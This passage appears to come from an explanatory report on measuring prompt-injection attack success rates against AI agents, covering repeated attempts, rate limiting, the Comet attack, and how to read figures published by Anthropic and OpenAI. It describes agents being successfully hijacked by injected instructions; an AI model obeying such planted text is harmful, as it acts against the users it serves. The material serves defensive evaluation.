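| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Real tries are rarely independent. Suppose the 1 per cent average comes from one task where the attack always succeeds and 99 where it never does. Repeating the attack on the same task then makes no difference. But an attacker who learns from each failed try can succeed more often than the formula implies. A developer should therefore report how many tasks the attack succeeded on at least once, as well as the average over all runs.

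Limiting repeated attempts helps for the same reason. If software blocks a sender after a few refused actions, the attacker gets only a few tries and stays towards the left of the table. Blocking helps less against someone who has perfected an invitation beforehand, as in the Comet attack.

### Reading developers' own figures

None of the 720 attempts in the outside test of Anthropic's auto mode succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. That is the upper end of the 95 per cent interval, which is roughly 3/n when n independent attempts produce no successes. Even at the 0.09 per cent success rate that Anthropic reports without auto mode, 720 attempts would produce no successes about half the time.

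These numbers aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's one in eight for GPT-5-Mini, a small and older model, because the attackers, tasks and numbers of tries all differ. Tests that several developers share may eventually allow a fairer comparison. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. Their co-authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. According to Hofer and colleagues, a recent competition of this kind confirmed that models from every family remain vulnerable.

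Before relying on a published attack success rate, a buyer should ask where the attack text entered the agent's input, how many attempts each test case allowed, which model wrote the attacks, whether that model could revise them, and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed under the same settings. The rate applies only to the configuration the vendor tested, so a developer who adds a calendar tool, changes the model or loosens a limit needs to run the tests again.
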